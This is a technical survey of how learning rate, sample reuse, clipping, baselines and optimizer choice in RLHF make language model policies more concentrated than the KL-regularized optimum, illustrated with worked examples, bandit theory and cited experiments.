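# How learning rate, sample reuse and optimizer choice concentrate language model policies in RLHF

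## What it means for a policy to be too concentrated at a given KL

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher on a measure of what people prefer. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example responses. It usually improves the typical response, but it also tends to make different responses to the same prompt more alike. Some of this narrowing is expected, because the training objective favors producing higher-scoring responses more often. Models may also narrow more than the objective requires, and ordinary training settings may be the cause. Testing this requires a definition of how concentrated a model should be.

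### The training procedure

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes the standard pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples produces a starting model. Annotators compare pairs of its responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each response y a score r(y). Developers fit it so that the logistic function of r(y₁) − r(y₂) matches the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model's parameters to raise the expected score. Many recent experiments replace the reward model with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one.

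The policy, written π, is the language model seen as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. The reference policy, π₀, is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of drift between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The KL is the average log-ratio of trained to reference probability over the trained policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes it as the distance covered by optimization. Classical RLHF maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the penalty rate for moving away from the reference.

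There are too many possible responses to enumerate, so training uses samples. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward function scores them, and the parameters move along an estimate of the policy gradient, which is the average of (r(y) − b) ∇log π(y). The baseline b reduces the estimate's noise without changing its expected value. REINFORCE applies this formula directly. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each one.

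PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value model, to supply the baseline, and it allows several updates from the same batch. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage (its reward relative to the baseline) by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time, and clips that ratio. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20 percent. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the clipping but drops the value model. It computes the advantage as a response's reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

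The learning rate scales how far the parameters move in one update. A PPO epoch is one full pass over a batch of sampled responses, so more epochs mean more updates from the same samples. The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of parameters. Adam, the common choice, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. None of these settings appears in the objective, so if training always reached the objective's maximum, they could affect only how long it took. This makes the maximum a good reference for comparison.

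### The KL-regularized optimum

The maximum has a closed form. For a single prompt, we choose probabilities π(y) that sum to one and maximize Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by adding a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiating with respect to π(y), and setting the result to zero.

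r(y) − β (log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and absorbing the constants into a normalizer Z, gives

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimum, πᵦ, is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential in the reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) rewrites the objective for any policy π as β log Z − β KL(π‖πᵦ), which is more useful for measuring excess. The optimum is therefore unique, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its KL from πᵦ.

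This target can itself be very concentrated. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the point with the ratio between two responses, in which Z cancels:

log [πᵦ(y₁)/πᵦ(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the reference gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum at β = 0.001, a commonly used value, makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference's ratio at every β. So if the reference strongly favors one of two equally rewarded correct answers, the optimum does too, and lowering β doesn't even them out. When the reward and the reference favor different responses, which one the optimum favors depends on β. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two responses had rewards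 of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. According to the formula, the optimum switches from favoring the first to favoring the second at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

So a model that has lost diversity may have been trained perfectly. The optimum gives every response a nonzero probability whenever the reference does, but that probability can be so small, such as 10⁻⁴³, that no user will ever see the response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, but the formula only guarantees that these probabilities are nonzero.

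### What remains when the penalty vanishes

Many runs set β to a tiny value or to zero. "Excess" still has a meaning in these runs, given by the limit of the formula as β goes to zero. For a response whose reward is Δ below the best, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the best responses by exp(−Δ/β), which goes to zero as β shrinks. Responses that tie for the best reward keep their reference ratios. The limit is therefore the reference policy restricted to the best-rewarded responses and rescaled to sum to one. Dymetman calls this the filtered model in the case of verifiable rewards, and proves that it has the lowest KL from the reference of all policies that always answer correctly. That KL is finite and equals −log A, where A is the reference's probability of a correct answer.

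When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer singles out the restricted reference. As Dymetman observes, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores the same as one that preserves all the reference's variety among correct answers. But *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that output diversity keeps declining without a KL term. Calling that decline excessive is a convention, since the objective does not include the restricted reference as a target. The convention seems reasonable because the restricted reference earns the same reward with the smallest possible departure from the original model.

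The convention has different consequences for verifiable and learned rewards. Verifiable rewards give many responses the same score, so the limit can be diverse. A learned reward model outputs real numbers, so two responses will almost never tie exactly, and the limit is a single response per prompt. Even total collapse would then not count as excess if training were run to the end. For learned rewards, the comparison is more useful earlier in training. Each level of expected reward strictly between the reference's and the highest available corresponds to exactly one positive β, and Dymetman shows that the optimum for that β has the least KL of any policy with that expected reward. One can therefore stop a run at any point where it has improved on the reference, measure its expected reward, and ask how much KL was needed to reach it.

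For verifiable rewards the answer is explicit. Raising accuracy on a prompt from A to μ costs at least

μ log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − A))

Raising accuracy from 50 to 90 percent takes 0.37 nats of KL, and raising it from 10 to 90 percent takes 1.76. The same formulas show why equal β is a poor basis for comparing models. Dymetman calculates that the optimum reaches 90 percent accuracy at β = 0.45 if the reference is right half the time, and at β = 0.23 if it is right a tenth of the time.

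The analysis so far considers every possible distribution, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Dymetman therefore distinguishes two gaps. The misspecification gap is between the optimum and the best policy the network can express, and the optimization gap is between that best policy and the one training finds. Only the optimization gap can depend on the learning rate, sample reuse or the optimizer.

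### Why equal KL leaves entropy open

Entropy is the average surprise of the policy's output, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), and low entropy means concentrated output. Expanding the logarithm in the definition of KL shows how KL and entropy are related. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states this relation as a lemma.

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π₀(y) − KL(π‖π₀)

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy with the reference, which is the average negative log-probability that the reference assigns to the trained policy's responses. If two policies have the same KL but different entropies, their cross-entropies must differ by the same amount. The policy with lower entropy therefore produces responses that are, on average, more likely under the reference.

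Comparing two policies against a reference that gives four possible responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 shows the size of the effect. One policy puts all its probability on the first response, and the other moves probability away from it.

| Policy | Probabilities | Cross-entropy with reference | KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 0 | 0.940 |
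| All on the first response | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0 |
| Moved to the others | 0.29, then 0.237 three times | 1.738 | 0.356 | 1.382 |

The two trained policies have drifted almost equally far from the reference, so KL alone does not distinguish them, even though one has no variety left and the other has more than the reference had. The more varied policy's entropy is close to the maximum for four responses, which is log 4, or 1.386 nats.

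The gap arises only when the reference is uneven. If the reference gave each of n responses the same probability, the cross-entropy would be log n for every policy and entropy would equal log n − KL, so policies with equal KL would have equal entropy. Language models are far from uniform over whole responses, so entropy can vary a lot at a given KL.

The collapsed policy in the table is the limiting optimum when the first response has the highest reward, so its collapse does not imply worse training. The spread policy is also an optimum, for a reward of 0 on the first response and 1 on each of the others, at β ≈ 0.57. Their entropies differ because the rewards differ. Comparing entropy at equal KL is therefore informative about training settings only if the runs share a reference policy, a reward function and a set of prompts.

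### Lower entropy at equal KL, and more KL at equal reward

Excess sharpening is concentration beyond that of the KL-regularized optimum. It can show up as lower entropy at the same KL or as higher KL at the same reward, and these two measurements can disagree.

If an automatic check accepts only the first two responses in the four-response example, the reference is correct with probability 0.8. Restricting it to correct answers gives (0.875, 0.125, 0, 0), with an entropy of 0.377 and a KL of 0.223, the minimum for perfect reward. A policy that always gives the first answer also gets perfect reward, but its KL is 0.357, which is 0.134 nats more than necessary, and its entropy is zero. This is a clear case of excess sharpening. A policy that gives each correct answer half the time gets perfect reward too, with a much higher KL of 0.637. It is not too concentrated, however, because its entropy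 is 0.693, higher than that of the restricted reference.

A policy with more KL than the optimum at equal reward has departed from the optimum, but a second measurement is needed to establish in which direction. Inferring lower reward from lower entropy is safer. At a given KL, the optimum earns more expected reward than any other policy, so a policy with lower entropy than the optimum at that KL must be earning less reward than is possible there. Between two real runs, neither of them optimal, lower entropy at the same KL does not guarantee lower reward, so an experimenter has to report reward, KL and entropy together.

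With verifiable rewards, no optimum has a KL above −log A. If a policy has drifted further than that, there is no optimum at equal KL to compare it with, and all the KL above that ceiling is excess. For a problem that the reference solves once in a hundred attempts (A = 0.01), the ceiling is 4.6 nats for the whole response. A drift of only 0.005 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 1,000 tokens, which exceeds it. Long reasoning responses can probably pass the ceiling through small, unimportant changes of wording, which is one more reason not to read KL as lost diversity.

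### Estimating KL from samples

Computing KL exactly requires a sum over all possible responses, so researchers estimate it. The simplest estimator, often called K1, samples responses from the trained policy and averages log [π(y)/π₀(y)]. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but noisy, and a small sample can give a negative estimate although KL is never negative. A popular alternative, K3, uses the ratio u = π₀(y)/π(y) and averages u − 1 − log u, which cannot be negative.

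Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose a third estimator. It computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled response, then sums over the positions. They tested the estimators on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning toward positive film reviews, with 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. The KL was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, K1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 and their estimator 0.11. K3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. K3 was inaccurate because of rare negative reviews that were quite likely under the original model but very unlikely under the fine-tuned one, which made u very large. This problem would probably get worse as a policy concentrates, which is when an accurate KL matters most.

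The KL in the formulas above is for the whole response, summed over its tokens, but training logs often show an average per token instead. An average of 0.02 nats per token amounts to 4 nats for a 200-token response and 20 nats for a 1,000-token response. Two runs with the same per-token average are therefore at equal KL only if their responses are about equally long, and reinforcement learning often changes response length. The same applies to entropy, which can also be summed over a response or averaged per token.

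According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, K3 is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the policy being measured. On other tokens, the result is still nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL. This problem arises from the second update onward when a run makes several updates from one batch. Amini and colleagues correct for it by weighting each old sample by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when drawn. When comparing finished checkpoints, drawing fresh responses is simpler.

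The estimator affects training as well as measurement, because the KL penalty relies on it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradients for different placements of the penalty. Subtracting K1 from the reward, as RLHF with PPO does, gives an unbiased gradient when every update uses fresh samples. Adding K1 directly to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise but in effect no penalty. Adding K3 to the loss, as GRPO does, gives a biased gradient. With outdated samples, all the arrangements studied give biased gradients. Two runs with the same nominal β may therefore be optimizing toward different targets, and changing the number of PPO epochs can also alter the effective penalty.

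Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with K1's gradient and 18 with that of their own, less noisy estimator, over the same range of β. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, and the algorithm was similar to REINFORCE. Their estimator produced 76 percent of the models on the joint frontier of reward against KL, where no other model has both higher reward and lower KL. The choice of estimator therefore changed the KL at equal reward while the learning rate, epochs and optimizer stayed the same, so a careful experiment on those settings has to hold the estimator fixed.

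### Why the measures of diversity disagree

Entropy treats each distinct string as a separate outcome. A policy that samples evenly from a thousand paraphrases of one opinion has an entropy of 6.9 nats, while a policy that chooses with equal probability between two fixed responses that express opposing opinions has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Semantic measures, which compare the meanings of responses, would rank the second policy as more diverse, but they depend on another model to score similarity.

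High entropy can also be a bad sign. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize posts, using a learned reward and an entropy bonus in place of the usual KL penalty. Because total entropy rises trivially as responses get longer, they normalized it by length. Even then, in the 1-billion-parameter model, the bonus declined in stable runs and grew in runs where the policy was exploiting the reward model, so the higher entropy in those runs did not reflect useful variety.

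Papers on verifiable rewards often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem, it depends only on the policy's accuracy p, as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and not on how many different correct solutions the policy produces. A policy that always writes the same correct proof has a perfect pass@k and zero entropy. Averaged over many problems, pass@k also reflects how accuracy is spread across them. If one policy solves every problem half the time and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but at k = 16 the first is near 100 percent and the second is still at 50. A fall in pass@k at large k therefore means that the policy now rarely or never solves some problems it used to solve. Its solutions to the remaining problems may or may not have become less varied.

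Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, report a case where measures of diversity conflict. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, once with a single update per batch and once with each batch split in two. The single-update run had higher entropy and lower KL throughout. Its answers to the AIME 2025 competition problems also overlapped less with one another, with a Self-BLEU (a score of shared word sequences) of 63.8 against 70.0. Its pass@1 was higher, at 38.4 percent against 36.2, but its pass@16 was lower, at 62.7 percent against 66.7. AIME 2025 has only thirty problems, so the pass@16 gap is little more than one problem and could easily be noise. Taken alone, though, the pass@16 figures would suggest that the single-update policy was less diverse. The runs were also not at equal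 KL.

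## What theory and exact small models predict

If every update uses the exact gradient of the objective, averaged over all prompts and all possible responses, and the steps are very small, the learning rate does not affect how concentrated a policy is at a given KL. Training then follows a curve through parameter space, and the curve's direction at each point depends only on the current parameters. Doubling the learning rate only doubles the speed along this curve. Two runs that differ only in learning rate therefore pass through the same policies, and their plots of entropy against KL coincide. The faster run loses entropy in fewer training steps, so a plot of entropy against steps cannot by itself establish excess sharpening. The argument holds for a neural network as well as for a small table of probabilities.

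Real training departs from these conditions in four ways. Steps are finite, so they can leave the curve. Gradients are estimated from samples, so they are noisy. Repeated passes over a finite batch fit the policy to that batch's sampling noise. An optimizer such as Adam rescales each parameter's step, so training follows a different curve.

### The shared curve is not always the optimum's

Even under ideal conditions, the policies on the curve that both runs follow need not be KL-regularized optima. Suppose the policy is a softmax over a short list of responses. Each response y has one adjustable number θ(y), called a logit, and π(y) is proportional to exp θ(y). The exact gradient for θ(y) is π(y) times the difference between the reward r(y) and the policy's average reward. Because of the factor π(y), the logits of likely responses change faster than those of unlikely responses with the same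 reward.

In the earlier four-response example, the reference probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a check accepts the first two responses. The gradient is 0.14 for the first logit and 0.02 for the second. Every KL-regularized optimum keeps the two correct responses at the reference's ratio of 7 to 1, but plain gradient ascent increases that ratio. Solving the equations of motion gives a ratio of 11.4 to 1 at 90 percent accuracy and about 54 to 1 at 99 percent, with no upper limit. This agrees with a remark in *Small steps no more* (2025) that, with exact gradients, softmax policies end on a single action from all starting points except a set of measure zero.

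Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the distribution, avoids the problem when gradients are exact. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give its update for a softmax policy, which adds η r(y) to each logit, where η is the learning rate. After t steps the policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(ηt r(y)), which is the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1/(ηt). An idealized Adam, with exact gradients and small steps, would do equally well in this example. It moves every logit by about the same amount in the direction of its gradient, so the logits of both correct responses rise together.

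| Method, stopped at 90 percent accuracy | Ratio of the two correct responses | KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient or idealized Adam (the optimum) | 7 to 1 | 0.037 | 0.733 |
| Plain gradient, very small steps | 11.4 to 1 | 0.046 | 0.646 |
| Plain gradient, one step of size 3.9 | 11.2 to 1 | 0.045 | 0.650 |

The plain gradient shows excess sharpening by both measures, with lower entropy and higher KL at the same reward. This excess is nearly the same at a very small learning rate and a very large one, so comparing learning rates would not reveal it. Finite steps alone only slightly reduce concentration here. The choice of optimizer matters much more, and in this noise-free case Adam's rescaling helps.

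### Sampling noise with two responses

Noise changes this. In a smaller example, a policy starts at 50/50 between two responses that both earn a reward of 1. Every policy has the same expected reward, so the starting policy is the KL-regularized optimum at every β, and any movement away from it is excess.

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and both earn a reward of 1. REINFORCE without a baseline samples one response and raises its logit by η(1 − p), where p is that response's current probability. It lowers the other logit by the same amount. With η = 1, each logit moves by 0.5, and the sampled response's probability rises from 50% to 73%. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.582 nats, and the KL divergence from the initial policy rises to 0.111 nats, with no gain in expected reward.

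Ten steps of size 0.1 add up to the same total, but each uses a fresh sample, so many of the updates cancel. Each step moves the log-odds between the two responses up or down by about 0.1, and after ten steps the squared log-odds average about 0.1. Near 50/50, entropy falls by about one eighth of the squared log-odds, so it falls by only about 0.012 nats on average.

In general, the policy initially loses about nη²/8 nats over n steps of size η. For a fixed total step size nη, the loss is proportional to the learning rate. A single step of size 1 on the average of ten samples also loses about 0.012 nats, so the loss depends on the learning rate relative to the batch size. Small steps only delay the loss, since roughly a hundred steps of size 0.1 accumulate as much noise as one step of size 1. A KL penalty limits the loss by pulling the policy back toward the reference. If the penalty's gradient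 is exact and η is well below β, the pull balances the noise at an average excess KL of about η/(8β), so halving the learning rate would halve the lasting excess.

Because the reference policy in this example is uniform, two runs with equal KL have equal entropy, and the excess is visible only as higher KL with no gain in reward.

In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive how one softmax update changes the entropy of a next-token distribution, to first order in the step. With samples from the current policy and a constant advantage, the first-order change averages zero. The loss of entropy in the two-response example comes entirely from the second-order term, which grows with η². Wang and colleagues argue that such terms are negligible because language model learning rates are around 10⁻⁶, which would make the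 effect small in practice. However, this figure does not settle how much the noise matters, because their calculation applies the learning rate directly to the logits. In a language model it applies to billions of parameters, and many tiny changes can add up to a much larger change in one logit.

### A second pass, a ratio limit and a baseline

Sample reuse makes the noise worse because the same chance draw is counted repeatedly. After the first step of size 1, the sampled response is 1.46 times as likely as when the policy drew it. Without clipping, a second pass weighted by this ratio moves the policy to 86/14, and entropy falls to 0.411. With a ratio limit of 1.2, the second pass leaves the policy at 73/27, because the response has a positive advantage and its ratio already exceeds the limit. Clipping does not prevent the first overshoot, because the ratio is always 1 at the start of a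 batch.

With smaller steps, more passes over the same sample can change the policy before clipping stops them. At a step size of 0.1, the first five passes change the policy, and clipping stops the sixth, leaving the policy at 62/38. Without clipping, ten passes over one sample lower entropy by 0.099 nats, about eight times the average reduction from ten fresh samples at the same step size.

Reuse would be harmless if the batch were infinite. The probability ratio times the reward, averaged over all the old policy's responses, equals the new policy's expected reward, so without clipping, later passes would follow the true gradient. Reuse causes problems because training treats a few samples as if they were the whole distribution.

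A group-mean baseline removes the effect when rewards are equal. If every sampled response earns 1, the mean is also 1, every advantage is zero, and GRPO and RLOO make no update. This protection ends once a group contains a wrong answer. Suppose a policy has two correct responses, A and B, and samples A together with a wrong response. A gets a positive advantage and its logit rises, while B's logit doesn't change, so which correct response gains still depends on chance. Learned rewards almost never tie, so the protection rarely applies to them. GRPO can even enlarge trivial differences, because with two samples per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of the same size however small the difference between the rewards.

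### Large steps on softmax bandits

Theorists have studied the same mechanism in bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. A prompt with a short list of possible responses is a bandit. Most of these theorists assume there is one best action and study whether a softmax policy finds it, so success means putting all probability on that action. Their results show when chance determines which action the policy converges to, though they don't measure lost diversity directly.

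In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used natural policy gradient to train a policy on two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. They used a baseline of −1, so both actions had positive advantages and sampling either one made it more likely. Across three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 of 100 runs settled on the worse action within 200 steps. Runs with larger step sizes also reached a near-deterministic policy sooner. Chung and colleagues call this behavior committal and prove that for any fixed negative baseline and any step size, the policy has a positive chance of choosing the worse action forever.

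They also tested how the baseline affects commitment when gradient noise is held equal. In a problem with three actions, they added 0.5 to the minimum-variance baseline in some runs and subtracted 0.5 in others, which gives gradients of equal variance. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline ended on the best action, while some with the lower one ended on the second best. Lower baselines also made entropy fall faster in a larger navigation task. Policies trained with the same learning rate and equally noisy gradients can therefore concentrate very differently, so an experiment on learning rate has to keep the baseline fixed.

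Mei and colleagues prove that stochastic natural gradient has a positive probability of locking onto any given action, while plain policy gradient converges to the best one in probability. They assume positive rewards observed without noise and a unique best action. Under plain policy gradient, each step shrinks as the sampled action's probability approaches one. Even if the policy samples the same action every time, the total probability of the others falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the policy will almost surely sample another action eventually. Natural gradient steps don't shrink this way, so the probability of the other actions can fall exponentially. Its sum over all steps is then finite, and the policy may never sample them again.

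They prove the same failure for a normalized method that divides the gradient by its length. Adam similarly divides by recent gradient size, so it may also weaken the brake, but it uses running averages for each parameter and the theorem does not cover it. With exact gradients, both failing methods converge much faster than plain policy gradient. As in the small examples above, rescaling helps when the gradient is exact but can amplify the effects of chance when it is not. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), subtracting the policy's expected reward as a baseline lets stochastic natural gradient reach the best action. The baseline works by making updates less aggressive rather than by reducing their variance.

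Later papers examine how large the steps of plain policy gradient can be. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves convergence to the best action with a sufficiently small constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* extends the proof to any constant rate, assuming that no two actions have the same average reward. Its simulations used four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, for which the older theory requires a learning rate below about 0.00007. At rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the best reward at a rate of 100, and three in ten were at a rate of 1,000. The stuck policies had put nearly all their probability on a worse action. The theorem guarantees that they eventually recover, but a language model run lasts only hundreds or thousands of updates, so the guarantee has little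 practical value for RLHF.

The replies to this work measure regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. For two actions, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, find a sharp learning rate threshold proportional to the reward gap between the actions. Regret grows only logarithmically with time below this threshold, but can grow as a power of time above it. With K actions, they show that the learning rate must also shrink in proportion to 1/K.

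In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) describes the case most like a prompt with several good answers, where two actions are almost equally good and many others are much worse. Unless the learning rate is of the order of the squared gap between the two good actions, the policy picks one of them more or less at random while it eliminates the bad ones. Sampling noise first puts one action slightly ahead. The gradient then widens the lead through the same factor π(y) that increased the 7 to 1 ratio in the four-response example. It keeps doing so as long as bad actions hold the average reward below the best. A larger learning rate makes the initial accidental lead larger.

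Lattimore analyzes a continuous-time approximation that he believes is accurate but has not proved to be. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), he proves a similar guarantee in discrete time and calls the small learning rate it requires "disappointing." With a reward gap of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the continuous-time version requires a logit step below about 7 × 10⁻⁷, a sufficient condition that may not be necessary. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) obtains logarithmic regret at small rates and allows ties among the worse actions, but still requires a unique best action. With verifiable rewards, many correct responses tie for best, so these guarantees don't apply to the case that matters most for diversity.

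### Reuse and clipping with four possible answers

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, simulated the effect of sample reuse on policies that choose among four answers. The rewards depend on the other responses in the same group. In most configurations, a response earns a quality score plus a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. In the others, the reward favors matching a target distribution. Many of these settings have a known fixed point, a policy that the average update leaves unchanged, and this policy often still uses several answers. This let them measure how far clipping and sample reuse move the trained policy from the fixed point.

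The exact version computed each expectation by listing every possible group and took four clipped steps per batch, with a ratio limit of 1.2 and a declining step size. At its peak, clipping was active on between 54 and 100 percent of samples, yet every run reached the fixed point of the plain update, with an error below 10⁻⁸ where all answers survived and below 10⁻³ where some died out. This happens because the first step does not move the policy at a fixed point, so all the ratios stay at 1 and nothing is clipped. Clipping can still alter the path, so this result doesn't establish equal entropy at equal KL partway through training.

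In the sampled version, each iteration drew 256 responses and took one, four or eight Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.05. The table gives the largest distance from the fixed point in any configuration, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in the four probabilities.

| Epochs per batch | Largest distance from the fixed point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.074 |

Gao and colleagues report that sample reuse shifted policies toward concentration. Even the largest shift was modest, at a distance of 0.074, or 3.7 percentage points of misplaced probability. This shift occurred with their corrected version of GRPO in groups of two. REINFORCE shifted by up to 0.063 at eight epochs, while GRPO in groups of four or eight stayed within 0.016. GRPO in groups of two did not shift, but it was already giving a single answer and could not concentrate further.

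These numbers probably understate the risk for ordinary rewards. The diversity bonus and the matching reward correct a policy that becomes too concentrated, so errors from one batch tend to fade. When correct answers earn equal reward and there is no KL penalty, nothing makes this correction, and the same errors could accumulate as they do in the two-response example. The simulation also kept the learning rate fixed as epochs increased, so eight epochs meant eight times as many steps. Some of the shift may therefore come from the policy moving further on each batch, as it would with a larger learning rate.

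### From four answers to a language model

Gao and colleagues checked part of their theory on a real network. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, to answer four-option prompts with a single letter, so they could read its exact policy from the probabilities of four tokens. In all 12 runs where a formula gives the fixed point, the final policy was within 0.018 of it by the same distance measure. The prediction therefore held in a large network with shared parameters when the answer was one token long. Those runs made one update per batch, so they didn't test sample reuse, and they provide little evidence about long responses.

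Each token in a long response often has only a few plausible options, so a simulation with four answers may be a reasonable model of one token choice. But excess concentration that is too small to notice in that simulation can add up to a large excess over a long response. A batch also contains very few of the possible complete responses. Most correct responses to a prompt never appear in training, so their probabilities rise only if the model generalizes from the ones that do.

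When responses share parameters, an update that favors one response usually raises the probability of its paraphrases too, which should make the choice between wordings less random than independent logits suggest. But the same update can also affect other prompts, so an accidental preference for one style could spread. The theory has only begun to include shared parameters. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee for any constant learning rate to policies whose logits are linear functions of shared features, under conditions on those features. Like the bandit results, this guarantee covers eventual convergence to the best action, not how much variety the policy keeps along the way.

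Step sizes in these models also can't be compared with a language model's learning rate. It is more useful to compare how much one update changes the probability of the responses it used. In the two-response example, a step of size 1 multiplies that probability by 1.46 and a step of 0.1 by 1.05. PPO implementations already compute this ratio for every token, so an experimenter could use it to judge which example a real run resembles.

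## Experiments that change the learning rate

A higher learning rate usually makes a policy's entropy fall in fewer training steps. Lian (2025) found this with PPO in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with verifiable rewards. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, also rose sooner at the higher rate but fluctuated more than at the lower rate of 10⁻⁶. Lian did not repeat the comparison for GRPO or for DAPO, a GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit.

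As the previous section explained, a change of speed alone would have the same effect. Two runs that differ only in speed should match whenever the sums of their learning rates over all steps so far are equal, and they should reach the same peak accuracy. With Adam the match is only approximate, because its running averages cover a set number of steps. Lian plots entropy against steps, which cannot distinguish excess sharpening from faster progress. The larger fluctuations hint at added noise, since a speed-up would fit the same fluctuations into fewer steps without enlarging them, but this is weak evidence without repeated seeds.

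### When a higher rate lowers the peak

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) compared three learning rates when training the OLMo-2 1B base model with GRPO. The reward came from an automatic check of GSM8K answers.

| Learning rate | Accuracy over 80 steps | Entropy at step 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.454 at the end, still rising | 0.516 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 at the end | 0.143 |
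| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.478 at step 30, then down to 0.372 | not given |

The two lower rates may differ only in how fast they train the policy. Summed over steps, the learning rate for 80 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁶ equals that for 24 steps at 10⁻⁵, so the slower run may be at an earlier point on the same path. If the run at 10⁻⁵ had an accuracy near 0.45 and an entropy near 0.52 at step 24, the rate changed only the speed. If its entropy was already much lower at that accuracy, the higher rate caused an additional loss of variety. Hou reports the two entropies only at step 80, but has published the run records, so others could check.

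The run at the highest rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, does not fit the explanation that a higher learning rate only speeds up training. Its accuracy peaked at 0.478 and then declined, while a longer run at 10⁻⁵ with the same seed peaked at 0.553 at step 150. If the rate affected only speed, the run at 3 × 10⁻⁵ should have reached 0.553 around step 50. The gap of 7.5 percentage points is well above the difference between two seeds in four GRPO variants that Hou also trained for 80 steps, which was at most 1.8 points. However, seeds differed more in some of Hou's other experiments, and the highest rate was run with only one seed. The higher rate probably led to a worse policy, but we can't tell whether that policy was also too concentrated without its entropy or KL.

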